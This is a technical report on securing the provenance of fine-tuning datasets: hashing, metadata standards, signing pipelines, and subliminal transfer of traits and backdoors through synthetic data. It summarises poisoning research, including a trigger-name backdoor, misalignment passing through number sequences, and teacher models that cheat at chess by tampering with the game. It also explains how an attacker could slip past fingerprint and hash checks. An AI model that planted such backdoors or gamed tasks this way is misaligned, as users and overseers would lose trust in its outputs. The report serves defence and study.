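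Most developers who fine-tune language models can avoid the problem with web addresses by storing the text itself, since 50,000 examples take up little space. Developers who fine-tune image models have less choice. Carlini and colleagues mention smaller collections, such as LAION-Aesthetics, that take almost all their entries from the big lists and so inherit the lists' expired domains.

### Fingerprints for datasets that nearly match

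Comparing two datasets' Merkle roots shows whether the roots match, but not how much the datasets overlap. *Datasig*, a prototype from the security company Trail of Bits, estimates that overlap. It hashes every example, then applies 400 scrambling functions to the hashes and keeps the smallest result from each. Two datasets with many examples in common will often have the same smallest value for a given function. The fraction of the 400 values that match estimates the Jaccard index, which is the number of examples the datasets share divided by the number of distinct examples across both.

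Trail of Bits tested the fingerprinting tool on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The tool estimated the similarity between the full training set and half of it at 52.5%, against a true figure of 50%. The expected error is about 5 percentage points, and longer fingerprints would reduce it. Neither party has to show the other its data, so a developer could use the tool to find out whether two vendors are selling largely the same examples, or which of its old datasets resemble one that a vendor has recalled.

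Datasig would be unreliable for detecting tampering. If an intruder rewrote 100 of 50,000 examples at random, all 400 values would have about a one in five chance of staying the same. An intruder who knew the functions that produce the values could improve those odds. At most 400 examples supply the smallest values, so the intruder could leave those alone, rewrite others, and adjust the wording of any new example that produced a smaller value. Reformatting, by contrast, can make Datasig exaggerate differences. It counts only identical examples as shared, so adding a full stop to every prompt in one of two nearly identical datasets would make them look unrelated.

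### What the existing formats record

Several organisations publish formats for describing datasets, but most of them had licensing, privacy or convenience in mind rather than attackers.

| Format | Main contents | Digests of the data | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data & Trust Alliance standard, now at OASIS | Origin, lineage, rights, privacy, intended use | Not among the baseline fields | Not among the baseline fields |
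| C2PA dataset credential | Location and digest of each file | Yes | Yes |
| CycloneDX | Components of a product, including datasets and models | Optional | Optional |
| SPDX | Components and licences; version 3.0 adds fields for datasets | Yes, for files | None in version 2.3 |
| Croissant | Description, licence, files and columns, so that software can load the data | Field for file digests | No |

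The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, wrote its standard with IBM and 18 other companies. In the Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, Lisa Bobbitt of Cisco lists the standard's baseline fields, which include a unique identifier, the issuer, the source, dates, the method of creation and the licence. These cover much of the top of the field list but little of the rest. The standards body OASIS has since taken over the work, and its committee aims to tag data at the level of databases, tables and columns, according to OASIS's *Call for Participation*. Tagging at this level is sensible for privacy, since a column of home addresses needs protection in every row. But poisoned examples are individual rows, and a description of the columns would not change if someone rewrote 200 of them. The standard is also unfinished. In its *Invitation to comment on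 DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026), OASIS asked for comments on a first draft by 12 June.

IBM tried the earlier version on its own data, including data for fine-tuning. According to IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024), reviews of new datasets became faster, though the company was changing its technology and procedures at the same time and had helped to write the standard. IBM also suggested that suppliers name the tool they used to protect privacy instead of stating whether the data were anonymised, because what counts as anonymised depends on the law. This suggestion is useful for any record, since a reviewer can check a tool's name and version much more easily than a supplier's judgement.

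The standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) comes closest to what a developer needs against tampering. It was designed to show where photos and videos came from, and C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends it to datasets. The publisher signs a manifest that lists every file with its digest. Text files have no room for an embedded manifest, so it goes in a separate file beside them. A fine-tuned model can also have a manifest, which lists the original model and the fine-tuning dataset as ingredients. The guidance also warns that an attacker can poison a model by changing how the data are split or the order in which training uses them, so the record should include both the split and the order.

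The manifest records one digest per file, so if all 50,000 examples sit in one file, it cannot show which example changed unless the publisher adds a Merkle root. One of the sample manifests in the guidance uses SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same digest. A dishonest vendor could prepare a harmless file and a poisoned one with the same digest, so developers should insist on SHA-256 or something equally strong.

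CycloneDX and SPDX began as software bills of materials and can list each dataset as an entry. C2PA notes that files in SPDX version 2.3 carry no signature, so the publisher has to sign them separately. Croissant, from the industry group MLCommons, has the same weakness. Meiklejohn and colleagues class it with other proposals that document a dataset without making the description verifiable.

A developer could combine these approaches by describing the dataset in Croissant or the OASIS format, putting the Merkle root and the history of each step in the same package, and signing the whole package.

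### How incomplete the documentation has been

Few public datasets come with records like these. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and legal experts, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023 and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence about 70% of the time. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the group's work as evidence that vague or missing metadata make it hard to reproduce results or comply with the law. A publisher who left out the licence, which users need before they can do anything with the data, is unlikely to have recorded the version of a filter, though the omission is no sign of tampering. IBM also reports that public information about a dataset's provenance can be missing or wrong, so its staff have to find the details by hand.

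Digests were just as rare in the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined. They later checked three large datasets that other groups had released after the first version of their paper, and none included digests.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* suggests that language models may be able to fill some gaps in lineage records by inferring where a dataset came from, but warns that they may also hallucinate. Even a correct inference would be poor evidence against tampering, because an attacker may have altered the data before anyone wrote the record. A developer who downloads an undocumented dataset can still compute its Merkle root on the day it arrives, which will expose any later change but cannot reveal anything about the dataset's past.

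## Disclosing which model wrote synthetic data

A model trained on 20,000 synthetic examples can pick up a trait from the generator even if a developer reads every example and finds nothing wrong. Researchers call this subliminal learning. A lineage record should therefore include the generator's ancestry and instructions as well as its name.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the rest. Afterwards the student showed a much stronger preference for owls.

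The same thing happened with other animals and with trees, and when the data was code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The researchers read many examples and asked language models to look for the traits, but neither approach found them reliably. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to Nature Asia's summary of that version, the mechanism is still unclear, and favourite animals and trees are very simple traits.

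Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated the experiment with cats. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 25,800 number sequences from a copy of the same model that had been instructed to love cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they updated all of its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only a very small add-on to the model, a common way to reduce computation. These figures are for the learning rate that gave the strongest effect in each case, so ordinary training may transfer less. With 500,000 sequences, updating all the weights also passed on the preference strongly. A buyer who tests a dataset with one training method may therefore see no effect, then get the trait when training with another.

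Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this happens. If the teacher and student started with identical weights, and the student takes one sufficiently small training step towards imitating the teacher's output, the student's weights move towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. Roughly, the change that made the teacher prefer owls also altered how it continues lists of numbers, and a student with the same starting weights can most easily imitate those lists by making some of the same change. The theorem covers only a single small step, whereas fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands, and it does not apply to models that started with different weights.

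The experimental results were consistent with this. Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 influenced each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

### Transfer between model families

This suggested that developers should use a generator from a different family than the model they were training. The rule has held up fairly well for number sequences. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. After training on numbers from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, an OLMo student chose cats 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% before.

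*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a skill. The researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. When they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on those answers, its letter-counting accuracy rose from 27% to 44%. A Nemotron model fine-tuned on the same answers stayed at about 10%.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found exceptions. In thousands of experiments with number sequences and small models, some preference was transferred in every type of pairing tested, including between models with different architectures, but transfer between different models was usually much weaker. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, and the median gain in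 probability among them was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14% of students did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often took so much training that it damaged the student's general language ability, which a developer would probably notice.

The rule is much less reliable for ordinary text. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Gemma 3 12B answered everyday questions with instructions to express a love of Catholicism, the UK, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. The researchers removed every answer that keyword filters or a language model connected with the target. Students from the Qwen and OLMo families still developed the preference, about as strongly as Gemma itself. The post acknowledges that this isn't strictly subliminal because the text keeps some associations, such as an answer in the Catholic set that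 compared homework to "a thorny crown".

A commenter then gave Claude Opus 4.5 a thousand answers from each set and asked it to name the hidden target. It identified the UK and New York, guessed Russia for Stalin, and missed the other two. This was a partial success, but the commenter had told it exactly what kind of attack to look for.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, compared students trained on stories from their own model family with students trained on stories from another. They gave a misaligned teacher an instruction that stated a stereotype as fact, had it write stories, and removed any that referred to the group in question. They trained students on the remaining stories, then asked the students questions with too little information to answer, such as who had probably planted a bomb. They scored how far the answers leaned towards the stereotype,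 up to a maximum of 100. A Mistral student's score rose by 19.3 points after training on stories from its own family and by 6.6 after training on stories from a Llama model. An OLMo student's score rose by 13.5 points with its own family's stories and fell by 2.7 with Llama's. Code carried less of the bias than stories did, and solutions to maths problems carried almost none.

A model can even pass on a trait without writing anything. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started with an existing set of preference data and used a model to choose a part of it. For each pair of answers, the model computed a score from the probabilities it gave them:

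score = [log P(better, with instruction) − log P(worse, with instruction)] − [log P(better) − log P(worse)]

An example scores high if a hidden instruction makes the model favor the better answer more strongly. The team kept the highest-scoring examples. Using an instruction to reply in Spanish, they produced a dataset that contained no Spanish, but a student model trained on it replied in Spanish. The effect transferred between model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that data selected this way also made different student models more sycophantic or misaligned.

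Shetty, Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain these results as many weak correlations adding up. Suppose a hidden instruction makes each of 20,000 answers 1% more likely. Nobody could notice that in a single answer, but the full set becomes 1.01^20,000, or about 10^86, times as likely. Fine-tuning adds up these small effects, and if two models represent text in similar ways, it shifts both in the same direction. This may be why prose transfers effects between model families more easily than numbers do, since the link between thorns and Catholicism exists in the world, where any model can learn it.

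Using a generator from another family is therefore still sensible, because it usually weakens the effect, but the developer still has to check what the generator was told to do. The developer also has to apply the rule to the models that filtered or ranked the data. Applying it requires knowing the generator's ancestry, which may not be clear from its name. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, is a Meta model that DeepSeek fine-tuned, although its name starts with "DeepSeek".

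### What a useful disclosure contains

Suppose the developer buys the 20,000 synthetic examples from a second vendor. The table shows a completed disclosure for them, which names a fictional generator called Harbor Coder.

| Field | Entry | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model and exact version | Harbor Coder 14B, release 1.2 | Partly, by running the model over the text |
| Digest of the weights | SHA-256, beginning 9c41 | Whether the public file matches; not whether the vendor used it |
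| Base model | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Partly, by comparing the two sets of weights |
| Fine-tuning history | 12,000 code reviews from the publisher's staff | Nothing, unless the publisher signed a lineage record |
| System prompt | Full text of the standing instructions | Partly, by generating new answers with it |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7; software version; random seeds | Partly, in the same way |
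| Filters and selection | 61,000 answers written, 20,000 kept; name and prompt of the model that ranked them | The counts and the ranking, if the vendor hands over the rejected answers |
| Dates | 3 to 9 June 2026 | Only that release 1.2 existed by then |

The vendor asserts most of this without proof. The weights' digest identifies an exact file that the buyer can test, but nothing in the table proves that the vendor ran that file. With a closed model, the buyer has no digest and can't compare weights, so has to rely on the provider's version name.

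Even an honest vendor may get a model's ancestry wrong. Tang and colleagues wanted Pythia models with different starting weights and used a published set that was supposed to have them. They found that the starting weights were the same and had to train new models.

The fine-tuning history belongs in the record because tests of the generator don't fully predict what it will pass on. In one of Tang and colleagues' experiments, teachers with about equally strong preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on where in their training documents the preference had appeared. The system prompt may matter even more, and a buyer can't infer it from the model's name. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, the misaligned teacher raised the bias score by 4.7 points without the stereotyped instruction and by 21.6 points with it.

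Disclosing the model also makes the data easier to inspect. Cho and colleagues built a screening test that measures whether a suspected instruction makes the text more likely, and compares the result with those for 20 neutral sentences of the same form. It flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 clean ones. But whoever runs the test has to guess the bias in advance and score the text with the model that wrote it. When the team used a model from another family, the test also flagged clean data. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) likewise reports that the words that reveal a bias seem to depend on which model wrote the dataset.

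### Checking the claimed generator

If the generator is downloadable, the obvious check is to rerun it with the same prompts and settings and compare the answers, but they often differ even when the vendor is honest. The same model computes slightly different probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one) on different hardware or when other requests are running alongside. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that these differences can change the text substantially when the temperature is above zero, meaning that the model sometimes picks less likely tokens. After one token changes, the rest of the answer may differ too. If each token had a 1 in 200 chance of changing, only 37% of 200-token answers would come out identical.

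A better method is to measure how probable the delivered text is under the claimed model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for hosted models, using a local copy of the claimed model to score the service's answers. It first adjusts for temperature, which removes many of the harmless differences between services, and then counts the answers that are still unusually improbable. The method stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest services tested. It also detected services that sent 10% of requests to another model, after a few hundred requests that cost cents.

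A buyer could try the same method on a dataset, though an undisclosed system prompt would shift the probabilities. The method seems well suited to catching a vendor that used a cheaper model for much of the order. It is less promising against an attacker who replaced only 200 of the 20,000 examples (1%). It may also fail to distinguish the disclosed model from a copy with a few hidden behaviors, because their ordinary answers would be nearly the same.

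Buyers don't have the weights of a closed model to score the text with, but some tests need only a live service. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies a model by asking many times for a one-token answer, such as a random number, because each model tends to give different answers. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that tests based on text can falsely accuse an honest provider, and instead compares which tools a model uses. Its test rejected the substitute in all 630 pairs of models tested.

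These tests identify the model that is answering now, which may not be the one that wrote the dataset. They are more useful to the vendor, who can run them while generating the data. *One Token Is Enough* cites an audit in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from Meta's published weights. A vendor who used such a service could name the wrong model in good faith.

Signed receipts would provide stronger evidence. For every answer, the model's provider would sign a statement giving the model version, the settings, the time, and digests of the prompt and answer. The buyer could hash each of the 20,000 examples and look for the matching receipt, without rerunning the model. An altered example would have no matching receipt. But the buyer must trust the provider about which model ran, and if the vendor ran a downloaded model on its own machines, it would be signing its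 own receipts. A trusted execution environment could help in that case. Receipts also can't reveal biased selection. If the vendor generated 61,000 answers and kept the 20,000 that best fitted a hidden aim, all 20,000 receipts would still be genuine.

A provider could also watermark the text. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves, differently for each token, and the software nudges the model towards one of them. Someone with the key can then count the tokens from the favoured half. In 200 tokens of unwatermarked text, the count should be about 100. If each token were an independent coin toss, a count of 140 or more would occur less than once in 100 million texts. Watermarking is less useful to this developer because code often allows only one sensible next token, which leaves little room for nudging. An attacker can also instruct a watermarked model to write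 poisoned text, which will then carry a genuine watermark.

The last option is to infer the generator from statistical traces. Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Training Data Provenance Verification*, developed TrainProVe, which tests whether a model was trained on a particular generator's images. It relies on the principle that two models trained for the same task on similar data should perform similarly on new data. It was right more than 99% of the time with four text-to-image generators, but that figure alone doesn't show how often it would identify the wrong generator. The method also examines a trained model, so a buyer would first have to train a trial model on the data. The results provide no evidence about text. Style is a poor substitute because ordinary data cleaning removes many of the clues, as when the Allen Institute deleted examples that mentioned other AI developers. *Auditor-Assisted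 Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes methods based only on output or style as weak against realistic substitution.

All four checks have trouble when a second model rewrites the text, and all except receipts also have trouble when a provider retires a closed model. The entries below are expectations based on how each check works.

| Check | After another model paraphrases the text | After the provider retires a closed model |
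|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Point to the paraphraser, if anyone | Impossible for outsiders |
| Signed receipts | No match, unless the paraphraser issues receipts too | Still valid, if the buyer kept the provider's public key |
| Watermark | Mostly gone | Readable only while someone keeps the key |
| Statistical attribution | Probably points to the paraphraser | Possible only with saved samples |

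The source of synthetic data is harder to identify when more models have worked on it. If one model writes the answers, another expands them and a third translates them, the text mostly carries the marks of the third. Receipts for every step would solve this if each provider issued them. A hidden trait can survive rewriting better than the evidence of its origin does, since the preference that Draganov and colleagues planted persisted after a different model paraphrased every sample.

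### Trade secrets, provider terms and mixed authorship

Vendors will object to disclosing their prompts and filters, because these are what they sell. They can keep them private and still commit to them. For a prompt, the vendor records a digest computed from the prompt and a secret random number, and shows the prompt only to an auditor or after an incident. The digest prevents the vendor from changing the prompt later without detection. Somebody independent should still read the prompt before the sale, because a hidden instruction would most likely be there. Vendors have a much weaker case for keeping the model's name and base model secret.

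A more awkward problem is that some providers' terms of service forbid customers to train competing models on their output. A vendor that has broken such terms will be tempted to name a different generator, since an honest disclosure would be a signed admission of the breach. The buyer inherits the legal risk and is entitled to know about it, but that gives the vendor no reason to be honest. It may work better to accept "undisclosed" as an entry and inspect those data more strictly, because a false name is worse than none if it sends the screener to the wrong model.

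Many examples also have no single author. An annotator may ask a model for a draft and correct it, or write two answers and let a model choose between them. A label for the whole dataset can't describe this, so the record should list, for each example, who or what wrote the prompt and who or what wrote, edited and selected the answer. Aden-Ali and colleagues show why selection needs its own entry even when people wrote every word. Keeping this record takes little work if the software fills in the entries automatically, but it still depends on the annotators' honesty.

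### An honest disclosure of a compromised generator

The vendor can fill in every field correctly and still sell harmful data if the publisher of Harbor Coder, or an intruder at the publisher, planted a hidden behavior in release 1.2. Dubiński and colleagues showed that a backdoor can pass from one model to another through generated data. They trained teacher models to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then had them write number sequences. Students trained on about 90,000 of these sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on the others. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Its students, also trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

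Both students learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to many possible tokens, whereas a purchased dataset would normally contain only the tokens the teacher chose. With those tokens alone, the French backdoor needed 4.5 million sequences and reached at most 17%, so 20,000 lists of numbers are unlikely to pass on such a backdoor. But the vendor is selling code, and a compromised generator could write the weak password checks directly into it.

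In June, the buyer could not tell from any of these fields that release 1.2 was compromised. But if the publisher announces the compromise in September, the buyer can search its records for the digest beginning 9c41, find the 20,000 examples, and trace every model it trained on them. If the records only labelled the data "synthetic", which is roughly all that some disclosure laws require, the buyer would have to guess which examples came from that release.

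## Signing each step and refusing data that fail the check

The buyer's September search for release 1.2 works only if nobody has rewritten the records since June. Developers protect the equivalent records for software with in-toto, Sigstore and SLSA. In-toto specifies what a statement about each step must contain, Sigstore shows who signed it, and SLSA grades how hard it is to forge.

### What in-toto, Sigstore and SLSA contribute

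In-toto divides production into steps. Whoever carries out a step signs a statement listing the digests of its input and output files. Each step's output should be the next step's input, so a checker can compare the digests to detect whether a file changed between steps. The project's owner signs a policy, called a layout, that lists the steps, their order and who may sign each one. Without a layout, an intruder could add an extra step, sign it, and leave the chain looking complete. A layout can also require two people to sign a risky step. Anyone with the key that signs layouts can change all of these rules, so that key needs the most protection.

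With Sigstore, the vendor doesn't have to guard a signing key for years. When the vendor signs a delivery, its software creates a new key pair, and an employee or automated job logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity for about ten minutes. The software signs the statement, adds the signature to a public transparency log and deletes the private key. Anyone can later check that the signature matches the file, that the log entry dates from those ten minutes, and that the certificate names the right identity. If someone recovered the private key after the certificate expired, any new signature they made with it would fail the check on the log entry's date.

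SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets requirements for provenance. The current version is 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). SLSA's *Build* page defines four levels for how a program is built from its source code. These levels apply fairly well to data, because a filter job also uses code to turn input files into an output file.

| Build level | Requirement | What it would mean for the filter job |
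|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | An engineer runs the filter on a laptop and keeps no record |
| L1 | Provenance exists, but may be unsigned | The script writes a record, which anyone could forge |
| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | The company's data platform signs the record, so later changes to the file show up |
| L3 | The platform also isolates jobs from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | The filter's code cannot forge its own record, even if an insider wrote it |

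Even at L3, an insider could still run a bad filter. The record would accurately show which filter ran, but somebody would have to compare that filter with the approved version. SLSA 1.2 also has a Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage the code. According to SLSA's *What's new* page, the track's second level covers history and provenance, and its third covers continuous enforcement of technical controls.

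### The example dataset from delivery to mixing

Suppose the developer runs Harbor Coder instead of buying its output. The filter drops 2,600 of the vendor's 30,000 examples and 1,800 of the model's 20,000, which leaves 45,600 for the mixed file.

| Step | What the signer hashes | Who signs | What the statement says | What the next step verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor delivery | The delivered file | The vendor's delivery account | Human annotators wrote these 30,000 examples between March and May | The certificate names the vendor, and the file matches its digest |
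| Generation | The model's weights, the prompts and the answers | The generation job | Harbor Coder 1.2 wrote these 20,000 answers with these settings | The weights match the publisher's digest, and the right job signed |
| Filtering | Both incoming files, the filter's code, both outgoing files and the dropped examples | The filter job | 50,000 examples went in, 4,400 were dropped and 45,600 remain | The inputs match the two earlier outputs, and the code is the approved version |
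| Mixing | Both filtered files, the mixing script and the mixed file | The mixing job | The file combines 27,400 vendor examples with 18,200 from the model | The training job opens a file with this digest |

The part of the filter's statement that covers the vendor's examples might look like this, with shortened digests:

```
output:     vendor-filtered.jsonl    sha256 71be...   27,400 examples
step:       filter
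inputs:     vendor-delivery.jsonl    sha256 e05d...   30,000 examples
            filter code, version 3.4 sha256 4a90...
settings:   remove near-duplicates above 0.9 similarity
dropped:    vendor-dropped.jsonl     sha256 c3f2...    2,600 examples
run by:     data platform, job 1182
finished:   12 June 2026, 14:05 UTC
signed by:  filter-job@developer.example
```

Real statements hold the same kind of information in a machine-readable format. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes the usual packaging, in which an envelope holds an in-toto statement and its signature, and a Sigstore bundle holds the envelope and the certificate or public key that a checker needs.

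If an intruder rewrites 200 examples in the mixed file, the training job does not open it. If an insider changes a line in the filter, the statement shows a code digest other than 4a90, which the layout does not allow. Editing the statement to hide the change would invalidate the platform's signature. These checks would not catch the annotator who prefers insecure programs or a backdoor in release 1.2.

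The last check in the table also works only if the training job runs it, and outsiders could confirm that only with evidence from the hardware.

### The admission gate

Someone has to make these comparisons every time data arrive, so it makes sense to automate them. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that checks models, datasets and software packages before they enter training, fine-tuning or deployment.

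The gate reads two sets of claims about each artifact. Training claims describe how the team made it, including the datasets' identifiers, versions and digests, the sampling method, the code, the software environment and the training settings. Release claims cover how to use it safely, including its name, digest and file format, any code inside it, security scan results and the permissions it needs. The training claims are in-toto statements with Sigstore signatures, and the release claims are a CycloneDX bill of materials.

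The gate first checks the file format and confirms that loading the file cannot run hidden code. It then verifies any signatures and provenance and scans for malicious code. For risky items, it can also use reports from security tools that monitored the item while it ran. Finally, it allows, quarantines or blocks the item and records the reasons.

Checking the format first is sensible for datasets too. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a malicious dataset ran code on the machine that processed it, through a custom loading script and a template in a configuration file. Such code could have taken over a gate that opened the dataset to look for its provenance.

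When signed provenance is missing, Tan and colleagues' gate relies on safe loading and scanning, and quarantines anything without enough evidence. In their worked example, a team downloads a model with no signing identity, in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing and how to fix it, for instance by repackaging the model in a safer format. If the model then tries to contact an outside server during a test in an isolated environment, the gate blocks it.

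The developer should probably treat a missing signature differently from a wrong one. Most public datasets have no signature, usually for innocent reasons, so quarantine and inspection are enough. If a signed digest doesn't match the file, somebody has changed the file since it was signed, and the gate should block it until they explain why.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a position paper with a planned evaluation and no results. Tan and colleagues intend to measure the gate's delay, its false alarms on harmless items, how often people make exceptions to the policy, and how many quarantine records include next steps for the reader. They also plan to measure coverage, the share of steps in an attack that trigger at least one of the gate's policies. Coverage will need careful interpretation because a gate that quarantined everything could score 100%. The three planned test scenarios are a compromised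 software package, malicious files on a model hub, and models with backdoors. None is a poisoned dataset, so even good results would provide little evidence about how well the gate works on fine-tuning data.

A strict check would also have very little provenance metadata to work with at present. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face name their training datasets in their metadata. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), bills of materials generated from Hugging Face models averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness. The weakest part was the documentation that people write themselves, with about 20% of the fields covered on average.

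The developer can partly make up for this by signing its own statement when an undocumented dataset arrives. The Dependency Track, a draft addition to SLSA, grades this kind of intake for software. According to SLSA's *Tracks* page, the first level, Inventoried, records the identity of everything that comes in. The second, Controlled, requires everything to come in through a set route and the platform to sign a record of the policies it applied. The third, Screened, requires that the route be impossible to bypass and that the signing system be isolated from incoming code, so that a malicious package cannot falsify its own record. Isolating the signing system would also suit datasets well, given how the intruder got into Hugging Face.

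### Model signing and the claimant model

The software industry has adapted these tools for AI models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signer lists every file in a release with its digest, then signs the list. The signature goes in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. Signers can use Sigstore, their company's certificates or an ordinary key.

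Signing the whole list matters because a model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that wrap a user's prompt. Publishers often sign the weights but not the templates, so checking the signature doesn't detect the attack. The attack would fail if the publisher signed the full release and the user checked all of it. A dataset has similar accompanying files, such as the script that loads it and the file that lists which examples belong to the training split.

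According to Maruseac and colleagues, the OMS list can include datasets. A dataset is just a collection of files, so the developer could sign its 45,600 examples with the existing tool. The format also has space for extra information, and the working group plans to add fields for the sources of the training data.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) gives advice on using such signatures. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry project hosted by OASIS. It recommends the "claimant model", in which a producer signs claims about a model and each user decides whose claims to trust. The claims come in three kinds:

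- An integrity claim ties a model to a digest.
- A provenance claim names the process and inputs that produced it.
- A property claim covers anything else, such as a score on a benchmark.

If a claim turns out to be false, the user can stop trusting whoever signed it. This gives producers a reason to be honest, but only when users are likely to discover a lie. A vendor that sells model-written examples as human work may never be caught.

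CoSAI advises producers to sign as early as possible and users to verify as close to use as possible. Signing a model at the end of training is better than signing it at publication, since an insider could tamper with it in between. By the same logic, the vendor's annotation software should sign each batch as the annotators finish it. If the vendor waits until delivery, an employee has weeks to change the file.

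CoSAI also describes three levels of maturity. At the first, organisations sign models as single objects. At the second, they link the signatures of models and their dependencies. At the third, they add detailed statements that software can check automatically against a policy. The dataset pipeline above would need the third level. CoSAI says its approach can extend to datasets once the software is ready, but the guidance concentrates on models.

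### Sentry and data that arrive in random order

Training software usually shuffles examples from different sources together and loads them in small batches. An ordinary file digest has to be checked before this happens, so the file could change between the check and the loading. Gan and Ghodsi built Sentry to check data as they reach the graphics processor (GPU).

Sentry uses a lattice hash. It computes a digest for each example, treats the digest as a row of numbers, and adds up the rows:

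total = h(example 1) + h(example 2) + ... + h(example n)

Each number wraps around to zero when it gets too large. Shuffling the examples doesn't change the total, because the order of addition doesn't matter. Sentry keeps a separate running total for each source, so it can check the vendor's 27,400 examples and the model's 18,200 even when every batch contains some of both. The sums also make filtering easy to check. If the developer subtracts the digests of the 2,600 dropped examples from the vendor's signed total, the result should equal the total for the 27,400 that remain.

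The researchers timed the complete loading process, including the checks, on 50,000 small images and about 40,000 text examples. Sentry was up to 27 times as fast as a CPU version for the images and up to 10 times as fast for the text. Some of the gain came from moving other work, such as resizing images, to the GPU. With batches of 32 text examples, authentication's share of the loading time fell from 76% on the CPU to 5% with Sentry. Going from one data source to 128 made authentication only 15% slower, and storing a digest for every example added 5% to 6.5% to the size of the datasets.

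Hashing speed was never much of an obstacle for this developer, though. Gan and Ghodsi needed up to 26 seconds to hash a model of about 8.6 gigabytes on a CPU. At that rate, hashing 50,000 text examples of 4 kilobytes each would take under a second. Sentry's speed is more useful for large image collections and for checking big models every time they load.

Sentry also has two weaknesses as a defence for training data. First, it compares the total with the signed one only after the last batch, when the model has already trained on everything once. A developer would have to discard that training if the check failed, or make a separate pass through the data first. Second, the total is only 64 bytes long. The Facebook engineers who developed this version of the lattice hash used 2,048 bytes, because an attacker can try many wordings of many examples until the changes cancel out in the sum. A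 short total makes that search much easier, so a developer should use the longer one.

### Signed weights and unsigned datasets

Several large companies now sign models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, since March 2025 the company has signed all its own models just before publishing them in its NGC catalogue. IBM signs every version of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, though it still labels the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype with Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, that signed models automatically when people uploaded them.

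None of these schemes covers datasets. Google (2025) listed datasets as a future goal when it announced the first stable version of its model-signing software, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also lists them as a future goal. In a 2026 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif describes a chain of signed statements from training data to a model's individual answers. The proposal is an individual draft with no official standing.

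Hugging Face lets users sign their changes to a repository, including dataset repositories, but does not require it. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* page explains that permission to upload does not prove authorship, since people can put someone else's name on a change. In June 2026 the hub began letting automated systems publish without a stored access token, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). This should reduce token leaks, but it only identifies the uploader and does not sign the data.

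A few people have signed datasets on their own initiative. Attestrum's *wikitext-103-sealed* is a Sigstore-signed copy of a well-known collection of Wikipedia text, and has no likes on Hugging Face. The *priorart package index* has a signed list of digests that its software verifies before it reads any other file, which is the right order. But it holds a search index, not training examples, and its page showed 21 downloads in a month.

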